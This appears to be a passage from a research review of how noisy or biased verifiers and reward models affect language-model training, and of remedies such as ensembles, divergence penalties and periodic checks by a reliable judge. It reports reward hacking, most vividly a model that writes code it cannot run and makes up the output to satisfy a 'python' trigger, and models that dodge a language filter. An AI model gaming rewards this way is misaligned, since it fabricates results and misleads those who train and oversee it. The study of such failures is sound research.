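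Several experiments found that models can improve substantially even when many rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and their model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for all of its responses to a problem. Its average score stayed within 1 point of the score without noise at noise rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the data are also consistent with a loss of almost 3 points at 20 percent noise. At 40 percent, the score dropped substantially.

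Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion and found no safe level of noise. They examined an influential dataset of mathematics answers labeled wrong and found that at least 16 percent were correct. After removing these, they trained models on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100 percent.

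They also tested the effect of real annotation errors in a task that turns questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 sampled training examples. Models trained on the corrected examples were 6 to 12 points more accurate than those trained on the originals.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the type of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the verifier was usually right about each problem over a whole run. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers stayed the same throughout training and were mistakes the model itself had made, so it could easily repeat them to earn a reward.

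This explanation is probably mostly right, but it doesn't cover everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones, and in most settings performance stayed close to the result with clean labels when up to 30 percent of answers were wrong. The dispute is also partly about what counts as harm, since some researchers would call Zhu and Kang's 1.5-point loss at 10 percent noise a sign of tolerance.

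### When the model learns to trigger the error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on the same task, long sums of decimal numbers. Systematic rejections of right answers and moderate random errors both delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

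Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. In one test, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6 percent with a correct verifier, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python". The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly, but to use the word "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

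Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. When the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, learning leveled off early. When they halved the accepted range, so that it included only errors that were too high or only errors that were too low, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse because the errors consistently pushed them in one direction.

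A reward model's preference for length or lists resembles the "Certainly" error, because a language model can easily produce either feature and can usually combine it with a good answer. Such a preference will therefore probably reduce quality more often than it causes collapse. Rewarding confident falsehoods could be worse, because they conflict with a correct answer.

Cheap AI judges can still work well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different AI judges to check each response against a list of criteria. Models trained with one inexpensive judge scored on average only 1 point below those trained with the best judge, and grading cost about 99 percent less than with the most expensive reference judges. How often a judge agreed with the reference judges did not reliably predict how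 well it trained a model. The reference judges were also AI models, so the test could miss errors that all the judges share.

### What the remedies leave in place

The most common defense is to limit how far the model diverges from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing divergence had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Stopping early can prevent a decline, but in the best-of-100 example the developer still loses 40 percent of the attainable gain at every level of optimization. Finding the right stopping point also requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's bias.

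Some methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning described the effect well. Adding a correction for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

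Another defense is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, for instance by averaging them. Averaging reduces independent errors, but if all the models learned from labelers who favor longer answers, the average favors them just as much. Separately built AI judges also make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

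*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble among its comparisons. With 400,000 training pairs and a small language model, the ensemble raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.1 to 72.8 percent but lowered the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 67.0 percent. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed to train and run the reward model.

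Duan and colleagues proposed a single reward model that builds each score from a few non-negative features and pushes the weights of the rest toward zero. On test pairs with deliberately longer losing responses, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.49 to 0.12. But the method has no information about which features are biases. It can drop a feature that contributes little to predicting the labels, but if labelers consistently prefer longer responses, length predicts their choices well, so training favors keeping it.

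Developers can also collect new labels on the optimized model's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the optimization into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if their formula holds in each round. The new labels give the reward model training data on very long answers, which reduces errors from extrapolation. They don't correct a preference that the new labelers share with the old ones.

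Statistical corrections for noise have a similar limitation. Zhu and Kang tried one that adjusts the training signal for the verifier's error rates, but even with the true rates, it did not compensate for wrong answers that depended on the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that methods from classification often estimate how likely each class is to be mistaken for each other class, which isn't possible when wrong answers can take any form.

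Occasional checks by a reliable judge are more promising. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a correct one. When the error would otherwise have made learning level off, using the correct verifier at every tenth step was mostly enough. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required the correct verifier at every second step. In most cases, the model still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.
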